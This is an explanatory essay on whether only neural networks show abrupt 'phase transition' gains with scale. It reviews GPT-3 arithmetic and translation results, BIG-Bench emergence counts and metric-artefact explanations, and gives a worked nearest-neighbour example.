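# Do only neural networks show phase transitions with scale?

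## What is claimed and what would test it

Machine learning programs learn tasks from examples, and most get better gradually as they grow or train on more data. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, have sometimes barely improved for a long stretch and then improved quickly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

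A threshold change, to use a neutral name, is a large change in behaviour over a narrow range of scale. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the total arithmetic used in training. Researchers often call such a change a phase transition, after the freezing and boiling of water. The question is whether only neural networks show threshold changes, or whether a simpler method, such as a straight-line fit or a collection of decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions), would also show them if someone made it large enough.

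### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that only neural networks show threshold changes with scale. A single well-documented threshold in any other method would refute it. The narrower version is that other methods have thresholds too, but some kinds occur only in neural networks. The practical version is that only neural networks gain broad new abilities, or overtake other methods, beyond some scale.

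No one appears to have published the strong version explicitly. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík comes closest in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), which attributes sudden gains to deep neural networks as such, calling them "a new field of complexity". But he compares them with hand-written symbolic programs, whose steps a reader can trace, and not with other methods that learn from data. He also argues that networks owe their powers to non-linear units, since a stack of purely linear layers collapses into a single linear layer. Decision trees are also non-linear, so this does not distinguish networks from them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also comes close. It describes emergence as the rule in deep learning and perhaps unusual for computer science, but it too omits a comparison with other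 learning methods.

Some writers build the restriction to neural networks into their definitions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper surveys only Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, though a footnote says that emergence in language processing might go back to work from 2004 or earlier. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified networks, defines emergence as a sudden improvement in a deep neural network. Someone who reads only definitions like these could come to believe the strong version of the claim, even though the definitions don't rest on any comparison with other kinds of model.

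Ziyin and Ueda (2022) openly defend the narrower version in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. They call certain transitions "deep-learning-unique" after proving that simplified networks with hidden layers have them and linear regression does not. They reject the strong version in passing, pointing out that the transition from too few parameters to more than enough also occurs in models that are not neural networks.

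Grokking is a rise in accuracy on new examples that comes long after a model has learned its training examples perfectly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, report a belief that grokking requires more than "lazy learning", the regime in which a network's internal description of its inputs hardly changes during training. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes a method without a neural network that grokked arithmetic problems, which is evidence against the stronger claim that only neural networks can grok. The two findings can be reconciled, because the non-neural method also revised its description of the inputs as it trained. Grokking may depend on that ability rather than on neural networks.

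The practical version rests on the field's recent history. Simpler methods tended to perform better when data and compute were scarce, and deep networks performed far better when both were plentiful. This pattern doesn't require a sudden jump in either method's performance. If one method's error falls slowly and another's starts higher but falls faster, the two curves must cross, and the second method becomes the better one even though both curves are smooth.

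The lopsided literature weakens the case for all three versions. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) notes that research on grokking has dealt mainly with neural networks. Krakauer and colleagues complain more broadly that claims of new abilities in language models assume that simpler models lack them, and that nobody has conclusively verified this. If few people have looked for thresholds in other methods, the shortage of reported thresholds is weak evidence that those methods lack them.

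### What counts as a neural network

A model class is a family of learning methods that share a basic design. Linear models, such as a straight-line fit (linear regression), predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. Nearest-neighbour methods find the training examples most similar to a new input and average their answers. Kernel machines also compare a new input with the training examples, but they use a chosen similarity function, called the kernel, and learn how much weight to give each example. Tree ensembles combine the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds.

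A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a non-linear function to it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so the hidden layers can learn to represent the inputs in a form that suits the task, which researchers call feature learning. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed representation chosen by its designer.

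The perceptron is a borderline case of a neural network, and how it is classified matters because some of the oldest results on thresholds in learning concern it. Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in 1958 as a model of the brain, and histories of neural networks usually start with it or near it. But it has no hidden layer. It compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off and outputs yes or no, which makes it a linear classifier. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, begin their short history of the subject with work from 1988 on the perceptron's capacity, the number of examples it can store. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits a later review by the physicist Wolfgang Kinzel with a systematic account of thresholds in perceptrons and in associative memories, where recall collapses once the network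 holds too many patterns.

Whether such results support the strong version or count against it depends on whether the perceptron is classed as a neural network or a linear model. The hidden layer is a more sensible place to draw the line, because feature learning starts there, and this makes the perceptron a linear model. Ziyin and Ueda call linear regression a network of depth zero, but the contrast they care about is also between no hidden layers and one. Their own networks are borderline too, because they have hidden layers but no non-linear function, so each one computes only a weighted sum. They still belong with neural networks, since training has to adjust several layers of weights that multiply one another.

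### Scale, training time and settings

A learning curve plots a model's error or accuracy against the amount of training data. A scaling law is a smooth formula that relates a model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, to its scale. Most scaling laws are power laws. For data the formula might read

L(D) = c + a · D^(−α),

where D is the number of examples, c is the loss that no amount of data will remove, and a and α are constants fitted to the measurements. If α is 0.1, every tenfold increase in data removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. No value of D is special in such a formula. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves for language models that keep to this sort of trend over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is why a sudden gain on a particular task came as a surprise.

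The three kinds of scale do not always increase together. Wei and colleagues plotted most of their results against training compute and noted that plots against parameter count look similar, because developers had usually raised both at once. Chinchilla and Gopher, two language models from DeepMind, are an exception, since they took similar compute to train but Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a physicist heating water changes one variable, temperature, whereas "scale" in a language model refers to an enormous body of text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both.

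Two quantities other than scale often appear on the horizontal axis. One is training time, the number of steps a single model has trained for. Grokking is a change over training time. Extra steps use more compute, so training time overlaps with scale, but a study of scale compares separate models, each trained to the end, while a grokking curve tracks one model during training. The other quantity is a setting such as regularisation strength, the size of the penalty that discourages large weights. Ziyin and Ueda's transitions occur as that penalty increases or decreases. Much of the evidence on abrupt change in neural networks concerns training time or settings, and it does not imply that a larger network would change abruptly too.

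Even with the right quantity on the axis, its spacing can mislead. *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024) describes the loss of language models as flat, then steeply falling, then flat again as data increase, and treats this as a phase transition that machine-learning theory would not predict. The shape appears on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and many unremarkable curves look like that on such an axis. For example, an error of 1/(1 + D/1000), where D is the number of examples, is 0.99 at ten examples, 0.91 at a hundred, 0.09 at ten thousand and 0.01 at a hundred thousand. This curve has the same shape on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear one it falls fastest at the start and then levels off.

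### Phase transitions, strict and loose

The comparison with physics goes back to Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson argued that knowing the laws of elementary particles is not enough to work out how large collections of them behave. A crystal, for instance, has a rigid order that its separate atoms lack. Wei and colleagues trace their general notion of emergence to this essay. They use the term for qualitative changes in behaviour that result from quantitative changes in a system. Anderson was more cautious about applying the idea outside physics. He tied sharp transitions to the limit of infinitely many particles, and he doubted that the simplest physical cases offered a useful parallel to "the truly complex cultural and biological ones".

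In the strict sense, a phase transition is a point where some quantity, or one of its derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on), is discontinuous. For example, water's density falls gradually by a few per cent between room temperature and 100 °C, then drops by a factor of about 1,600 when the water boils. Physicists call a transition first-order if the basic quantity itself jumps, as density does here. They call it continuous, or second-order, if the quantity doesn't jump but its behaviour changes abruptly at one point, as when cooling iron starts to magnetise at a critical temperature.

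Strictly speaking, no finite amount of water has a phase transition. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives the reason. In statistical physics, the bulk properties of a system follow from one sum over all the arrangements its particles can take,

Z = Σ exp(−H/T),

where H is the energy of an arrangement and T is the temperature. Each term is smooth and positive. A finite sum of such terms is smooth and positive too, and so is its logarithm, which gives the system's free energy. Nothing in it can break. An infinite sum can.

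A simple model shows how a slope turns into a jump as a system grows. Suppose N tiny magnets are locked together so that they all point up or all point down, in an outside field of strength h. In suitable units, their average direction is tanh(Nh), an S-shaped curve that climbs from −0.76 to 0.76 as h goes from −1/N to 1/N. The slope is easy to see with ten magnets, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump with 10^25, roughly the number of molecules in a glass of water.

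Trained models are also finite, which softens their transitions. Lavie and colleagues show how this happens when two solutions compete. The probability of the worse solution relative to the better one is roughly exp(−ΛΔ), where Δ is the gap between them and Λ grows with the size of the system. For a gap of 0.01, a Λ of 100 gives a ratio of 0.37, so both solutions have substantial probability and the average shifts gradually as conditions change. A Λ of 10,000 gives a ratio of about 4 × 10^−44, so the system switches from one solution to the other almost at once.

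Ziyin and Ueda define an nth-order transition as a point where the nth derivative of the lowest achievable loss is the first to be discontinuous. By this definition even a small network can have a transition, because its lowest achievable loss can have a kink. But their theory still relies on a limit, zero temperature, where training has no randomness and always ends at the exact minimum. They also vary a penalty, which is continuous, whereas parameters and training examples come in whole numbers, and a curve defined only at whole numbers has no derivative. A strict transition with scale therefore exists only in some infinite limit, and a real model can show at most a very steep rise.

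Most people who write about language models use the term "phase transition" loosely. Wei and colleagues use it for a dramatic change in overall behaviour that no one would have foreseen from smaller systems, and they credit this usage to Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg in 1987. That early work was not about trained neural networks. *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (Shrager, Hogg and Huberman, 1987) studied programs that find closely related items by passing numerical values along the links of a network, and it reported abrupt changes as the links or the strength of activation varied. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Chover, 1987) distinguished finite from infinite systems in models of brain tissue. It showed that transitions must exist in infinite arrays, while finite arrays may have only distinct changes in their temporary behaviour. *Evidence of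 Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* summarises a review by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, who say that deep learning runs far from the equilibrium that the physics assumes, so "phase transition" is a metaphor there.

### What a fair test needs

Testing the strong version requires giving two model classes the same task, scoring them with the same metric and plotting the results against the same axis, and each step is harder than it sounds.

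The task is the first obstacle, because many of the reported jumps involve written instructions or questions that linear regression cannot take as input. Small problems such as arithmetic on a clock face suit both neural networks and other models, but results on them have little bearing on the practical version of the question. The score also matters, because *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) contains evidence that reported jumps disappear under different metrics or better statistics. If a network is graded on exact answers and a kernel machine on its average error, a difference between scores can be mistaken for a difference between model classes.

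The amount of training data is a better common measure of scale than parameter count, because it means the same thing for every class of model. A nearest-neighbour method has almost no parameters in the usual sense, and a standard kernel machine has one weight per training example, so its parameter count is the size of its training set. Compute would also work, but it takes more bookkeeping.

A test also needs enough sizes to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. The addition example has no measurements between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold. Accuracy might have jumped from 8% to 80% at one point in that gap or climbed steadily across it, and the three measurements are consistent with both. Claiming a strict phase transition requires stronger evidence. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets the standard by analogy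 with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists simulate at a series of grid sizes. If the steep part of the curve keeps narrowing in a regular way as the system grows, a true discontinuity in the limit of infinite size becomes believable.

Lavie and colleagues come close to this design, though only within neural networks. They trained two versions of a one-layer network to copy the previous symbol in a sequence, and varied the number of training sequences. The versions differed in one part of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position draws on the others. With the usual softmax function, which turns raw scores into shares that add up to one, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 sequences. With a linear function instead, the loss fell quickly but continuously, levelled off, and then declined slowly. Both versions are neural networks with the same task, score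 and axis, so being a neural network cannot by itself explain the abrupt drop.

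## Sudden gains reported in large language models

The evidence that made sudden gains famous dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns language models now several generations old. Much of it comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, so compute increased with the number of parameters.

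The researchers tested the models by few-shot prompting. They put solved examples into the model's input (50 for sums, 64 for translations), added a new problem and let the model continue the text. The results impressed people in large part because this process doesn't change the model's parameters, and nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to add or translate.

### GPT-3's arithmetic and translation

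The arithmetic scores below are the percentage of answers that were exactly right. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a human translation.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Romanian to English (BLEU) | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
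| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 2.90 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.85 | 29.2 | 17.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 6.10 | 34.8 | 23.0 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.40 | 7.05 | 37.0 | 26.6 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 29.7 |

Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% while the parameter count grows more than fiftyfold, then rises sharply. Accuracy on two-digit addition rises sharply one model size earlier. To check whether the largest model had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

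Translation is the other famous case. People often read the GPT-3 graph as showing a rise from about 5 to 25 BLEU between 100 million and 400 million parameters. In the table, that rise is the step between the two smallest models, and its size depends on the language pair. The GPT-3 researchers described translation as improving smoothly with model size. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the first step is by far the largest and later gains are modest. But only one model comes before the jump, so the graph has no long flat stretch like the one for addition and does not show that the rise was sudden.

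The prompt also affects the model size at which scores jump. Without any solved examples, Romanian-to-English scores stay around 3 up to 1.3 billion parameters, reach 16.3 at 2.7 billion, drop to 8.3 at 6.7 billion and recover to 20.2 at 13 billion. The same eight models therefore seem to learn to translate at either 350 million or 2.7 billion parameters, depending on the prompt.

### From a few curves to 137 abilities

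Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the loss of large models falls smoothly with scale, while their scores on specific tasks can jump abruptly. Besides addition, their examples included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Their third example, writing short programs, is weaker. Google's models went from solving 6% of problems to 13% as parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

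"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" compares the contrast between smooth overall loss and sudden gains on specific tasks to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. As a simplified example, suppose the loss is an average over a thousand tasks, and a model fails each one completely below some size and masters it above that size. If those sizes are spread out evenly, each new success lowers the average by only a thousandth, and the overall curve looks smooth. So a smooth loss is compatible with sudden gains, although it isn't evidence for them. The same calculation would apply to any learner whose tasks had separate thresholds, whether or not it was a neural network.

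Wei and colleagues then collected cases from several model families, chiefly GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They looked for scores that stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above it. They also counted techniques that help only larger models, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, which improved LaMDA's answers to maths word problems only from 68 billion parameters. The sizes at which gains appeared vary widely. Writing out intermediate steps improved eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, after extra training on such steps, while Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to beat chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

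Wei and colleagues' most systematic evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. They sorted 210 of them by hand and classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance, and 40 as fitting none of these descriptions. Even in the paper that made emergence famous, most tasks did not show it. Five versions of "simple arithmetic" are on the smooth list, although arithmetic is the best-known example of a jump. The tasks on which no model beat chance include Python programming, which later models do routinely.

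*Emergence* (2025), an overview of the idea across several sciences, credits Wei and colleagues with making talk of phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". Their work was concrete, but calling it rigorous is generous, because two of the researchers decided together which curves counted as sudden. They thought any numerical rule for "near-random" would only hide the same judgement. BIG-Bench's designers reported a sudden jump in at least one task, identifying chemical elements, that Wei and colleagues listed as improving smoothly.

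The often-repeated figure of 137 emergent abilities comes from a web page, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, on which Wei invited readers to email him any he had missed. It counts only positive cases, and there is no matching count of abilities that improved gradually, so it can't be used to estimate how common sudden gains are.

These thresholds also depend partly on how a model was built, so they are not fixed properties of the tasks. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only from 68 billion parameters, but another group later got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

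### How many sizes it takes

BIG-Bench's designers proposed two numbers for telling a jump from a steady climb. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas:

linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

Here each d is the change in score from one model size to the next, and I is the gap between the best and worst scores, made negative if the larger of those two models has the worst score. One very large step among many small ones raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so a sudden jump in score produces high breakthroughness and low linearity.

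With two model sizes there is only one d, and both numbers equal 1 for any improvement. With three sizes there are two values of d, and the median of two values is their mean, so the numbers still coincide. Scores of 0, 0 and 80 get a breakthroughness of 1.4, while evenly spaced scores of 0, 40 and 80 get 2. Breakthroughness needs at least four sizes to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb.

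GPT-3's eight sizes are enough to calculate breakthroughness and linearity. Three-digit addition scores about 320 for breakthroughness and 2.9 for linearity, and Romanian-to-English translation scores about 11 and 4.8. A perfectly even climb would score 7 on both. But the formulas do not account for the long gap between GPT-3's last two sizes. If accuracy on three-digit addition climbed steadily across that gap, each doubling of parameters added about 19 percentage points. The doubling just before the gap added about 8 points, and earlier ones added almost nothing, so the curve steepens even without a jump.

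Other model families have the same problem. Gopher has no version between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a 39-fold gap, and its jump on MMLU occurs in that gap. LaMDA has 13 sizes, and the two largest differ by only a factor of two. However, the largest was also trained on 2.3 times as much text as the second largest, so a gain between them could come from more parameters, more data or both.

Testing a model repeatedly during training gives many more data points. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) did this for 12 BIG-Bench tasks with steady gains and 6 with sudden gains. It plotted accuracy against perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Accuracy on the 6 tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, while accuracy on the other 12 rose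 gradually. This makes it less likely that widely spaced model sizes created all the steep curves. The scoring rule may still explain them, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and curves may differ between training runs.

### Looking inside the models

More recent work has moved away from benchmark curves. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note that researchers still disagree on a definition of emergence, and that the dispute over whether the jumps are real has relied entirely on these curves. They adopt a stricter standard from Krakauer and colleagues, in which the evidence for emergence is strongest when a simplified mechanism inside the network explains the ability. Researchers would need to find a small circuit that tracks the ability, then show that altering the circuit changes the behaviour and that the circuit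 predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Such evidence is starting to appear for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 remain untested.

Samuel Anderson's *The Geometry of Thought* (January 2026) reported another kind of internal change. Anderson compared two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on more than 25,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning. As a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers at each word, called a hidden state, and the successive states trace a path. Anderson counted the independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in those paths. For legal reasoning, the count fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For science it barely changed (237 to 235), and for mathematics it stayed at 501. The programming paths changed differently, forming more distinct clusters.

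Anderson calls these changes phase transitions that depend on the subject, but two model sizes can't establish that, because a steady loss of about 70 directions with every doubling of parameters would also take legal reasoning from 501 to 274. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than parameter count. The count is 501 for law in the small model and for mathematics in both, which may point to a ceiling in the measurement. If so, the mathematics figure could hide a real change. Still, the contrast between subjects suggests that increasing scale needn't reorganise everything a model does at once.

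### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained a non-neural method at a series of sizes on the tasks where the jumps appeared. The survey by Berti and colleagues doesn't provide that comparison either, since it covers only text-based language models and the systems built on them. For the survey's main section on emergent abilities, Berti and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities" together with "Large Language model", which would have turned up a threshold in a tree ensemble only by accident.

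Non-neural methods appear in two comparisons, each with a single score. For French-to-English translation, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compares GPT-3's 39.2 BLEU with 35.0 for a phrase-based system, an older kind of translator that assembles sentences from stored pairs of phrases. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict how people would rate films, and compared them with a method that predicts the film's average rating for everyone. The average-rating method had a typical error of 0.98 stars. The language models' error fell smoothly from 1.06 to 0.94 as they grew, so the larger ones were more accurate than the average-rating method. Neither comparison shows how the non-neural method's performance changes with its own scale.

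If the sudden gains reported in large language models hold up under scrutiny, they can support the claim that neural networks have threshold changes. Showing that only neural networks have them would also require evidence that other model classes do not.

A proper control would be hard to build, because a kernel machine or a tree ensemble can't follow a prompt and needs its own training set for each task. Training such a model and a neural network directly on addition would discard the most surprising feature of the GPT-3 result, that the ability appeared without specific training. How the numbers are represented could also determine the result. Linear regression learns addition perfectly from a few examples if it receives the two numbers as quantities and returns their total, because the total is a weighted sum of the inputs. It fails if it has to return only the last digit, because that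 digit rises from 8 + 0 to 8 + 1 but drops to 0 at 8 + 2, and a weighted sum can't rise and then fall as one input increases.

An n-gram model would be a closer match. This older type of language model has no neural network and predicts the next word by counting which words followed the last few in its training text. It accepts any prompt, and developers can scale it up by adding training text. But it uses only the last few words of a prompt, so nearly all of the solved examples would have no effect on its predictions, and it would probably fail most of these tasks at any affordable size.

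Even that result would be hard to interpret, as GPT-3's score on the Word in Context task shows. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change that GPT-3's developers had suggested. A flat curve for an n-gram model could likewise mean that the method has no threshold or that nobody has built a large enough model.

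## How a scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into a jump

GPT-3's addition scores count a sum as correct only if every digit is correct. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden gains reported up to 2023 probably came from harsh scores like this one, not from sudden changes in the models. Their argument takes a few lines of algebra that aren't specific to neural networks.

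### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

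Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability of getting a single token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)).

Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the score requires all of them to be right. If mistakes at different positions are independent, the probabilities multiply:

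exact match = p(N)^L = exp(−L · (c/N)^a).

The power law is an illustration, and other smooth declines in loss lead to similar results. The table shows the calculation for a five-token answer. Its last column gives the model sizes that would produce these losses if a were 0.5.

| Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Exact match on five tokens | Average number of wrong tokens | Parameters, relative to the first row |
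|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 43 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 520 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.2 from the first row to the second and again from the second to the third. The average number of wrong tokens falls by one each time. But exact match rises by 14 percentage points on the first step and 42 on the second.

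In the formula of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, a longer answer only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, although they write that longer answers produce sharp curves. Multiplying the answer length L by five has the same effect as multiplying c by 5^(1/a), which is 25 when a is 0.5, so the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to models 25 times larger. Both start flat, but the flat part of the one-token curve lies among models that may be too small for anyone to test. On both curves, raising exact match from 10% to 90% takes 480 times as many parameters, or 22 times as many if a is 1. So the scoring rule can explain why an ability appears late, but it explains a very steep rise only if the loss falls fast.

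The paper acknowledges in a footnote that mistakes at different positions are not independent, but the sharpening depends on independence. If a model that gets one token right always gets the rest right too, exact match equals accuracy per token, and a model with 0.7 per token scores 0.7 instead of 0.17. Real models presumably lie between these extremes. In the paper's arithmetic tests, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as it would if mistakes were independent.

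A smooth curve can also look abrupt when a test has too few questions or a study includes too few large models. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.3 gets about 0.24% of five-token answers right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, and its developers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right. Someone who tested only the smallest and largest models in the table would see exact match go from 3% to 86% in one step.

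### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision networks

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the argument on GPT-3. They had the four sizes then available to the public (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When scored by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on longer answers. When the same answers were rescored by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the models improved gradually with size. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more problems exactly right than would be expected by chance.

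This test could still miss a jump in the 26-fold gap between the two largest models. Edit distance can also fall when a model has learned to write answers of the right length but not to add, because those answers need fewer insertions and deletions to correct.

OpenAI's published scores for three-digit addition provide another check on the formula. If it holds, minus the logarithm of exact match should fall as a power law. This quantity fell only from 6.5 to 4.7 as GPT-3 grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase. It then nearly halved, to 2.5, when the parameter count roughly doubled to 13 billion, and it was 0.22 at 175 billion. No single power law fits these numbers. Lucky guesses might explain the mismatch, since the six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got only between 3 and 18 of 2,000 sums right, and a model that can roughly estimate the size of the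 answer will sometimes hit it by accident. Such hits would hide any steady improvement, so the scores are compatible with a smooth trend but are not evidence for one.

In the second test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo calculated BIG-Bench's breakthroughness measure for every combination of task, scoring rule and model family. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 scoring rules. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules, because rules that apply to most tasks would account for most of the cases even if they did nothing to produce jumps.

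BIG-Bench also gives researchers many chances to find a jump by luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million, which seems to be a slip).

Multiple-choice accuracy needs a different explanation from exact match because it doesn't require a string of correct tokens. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. On a question with two options, the score flips from 0 to 1 when the right option's probability passes 0.5, even if that probability rises slowly. But accuracy on a test is an average over many questions, so it rises gradually unless most of them flip at about the same model size. The scoring rule alone can't explain a jump on a whole multiple-choice test.

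The researchers rescored LaMDA's public answers using the Brier score instead of multiple-choice accuracy, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns to the options and the ideal probabilities (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

The third test created jumps in image-processing networks, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, that share rose abruptly. Two other kinds of network, trained to recognise handwritten characters, improved steadily on single images but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the score required several images in a row to be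 right. These experiments show that a harsh score can create a jump, but not that one created GPT-3's.

### The same jump in a nearest-neighbour classifier

The derivation applies to any kind of program whose accuracy on each part of the answer improves smoothly with scale, provided the score requires every part to be right. The paper's experiments all used neural networks, but a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same result in an example simple enough to calculate exactly.

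Suppose the classifier has to read 1,000 different printed symbols, all equally common and all in one typeface. Copies of a symbol are identical, so the most similar training example has the right label if that symbol appeared in training and a wrong one if it didn't. Each training example has a 0.999 chance of being some other symbol, so after D examples the accuracy per symbol is

1 − 0.999^D.

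Now test the classifier on random codes of five symbols, and count a code as correct only if all five symbols are.

| Training examples | Symbols read correctly | Five-symbol codes read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.0008% |
| 300 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

On a test of 200 codes, this classifier would probably score zero with 100 or 300 training examples, about 10% at the next size up, and about 78% with 3,000. Between 300 and 3,000 examples, the only change in the classifier is that it stores more symbols. A kernel machine or a tree ensemble would produce a similar curve if its accuracy per symbol rose smoothly from low to high.

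If a jump created by the scoring rule counts as a threshold change, then nearest neighbours have threshold changes too, and the strong version of the claim is false. If it doesn't count, the neural-network jumps with the same cause don't count either, and only jumps that remain under a different scoring rule can support the strong version.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, because a program that gets 86% of sums right may be useful when one that gets 17% right is not. But a nearest-neighbour classifier that reads codes may also become useful only above some accuracy, so a threshold in usefulness doesn't show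 that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

Wei's other examples are harder to attribute to the scoring rule. On some BIG-Bench tasks, several scores that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. On one task, writing English words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply. The derivation assumes a smooth loss, so it can't explain that curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* later reported jumps in the probability of the right token.

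Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. Raising accuracy per token to a power can't cause the fall, because a model with higher accuracy per token always has a higher exact-match score too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo allow for such cases. They argue that earlier reports of emergent abilities in language models were probably artefacts of the analysis, but they explicitly don't rule out such abilities. Later summaries sometimes omit this qualification. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that underlying measures such as loss follow a smooth, predictable power law, without mentioning tasks where the loss bends.

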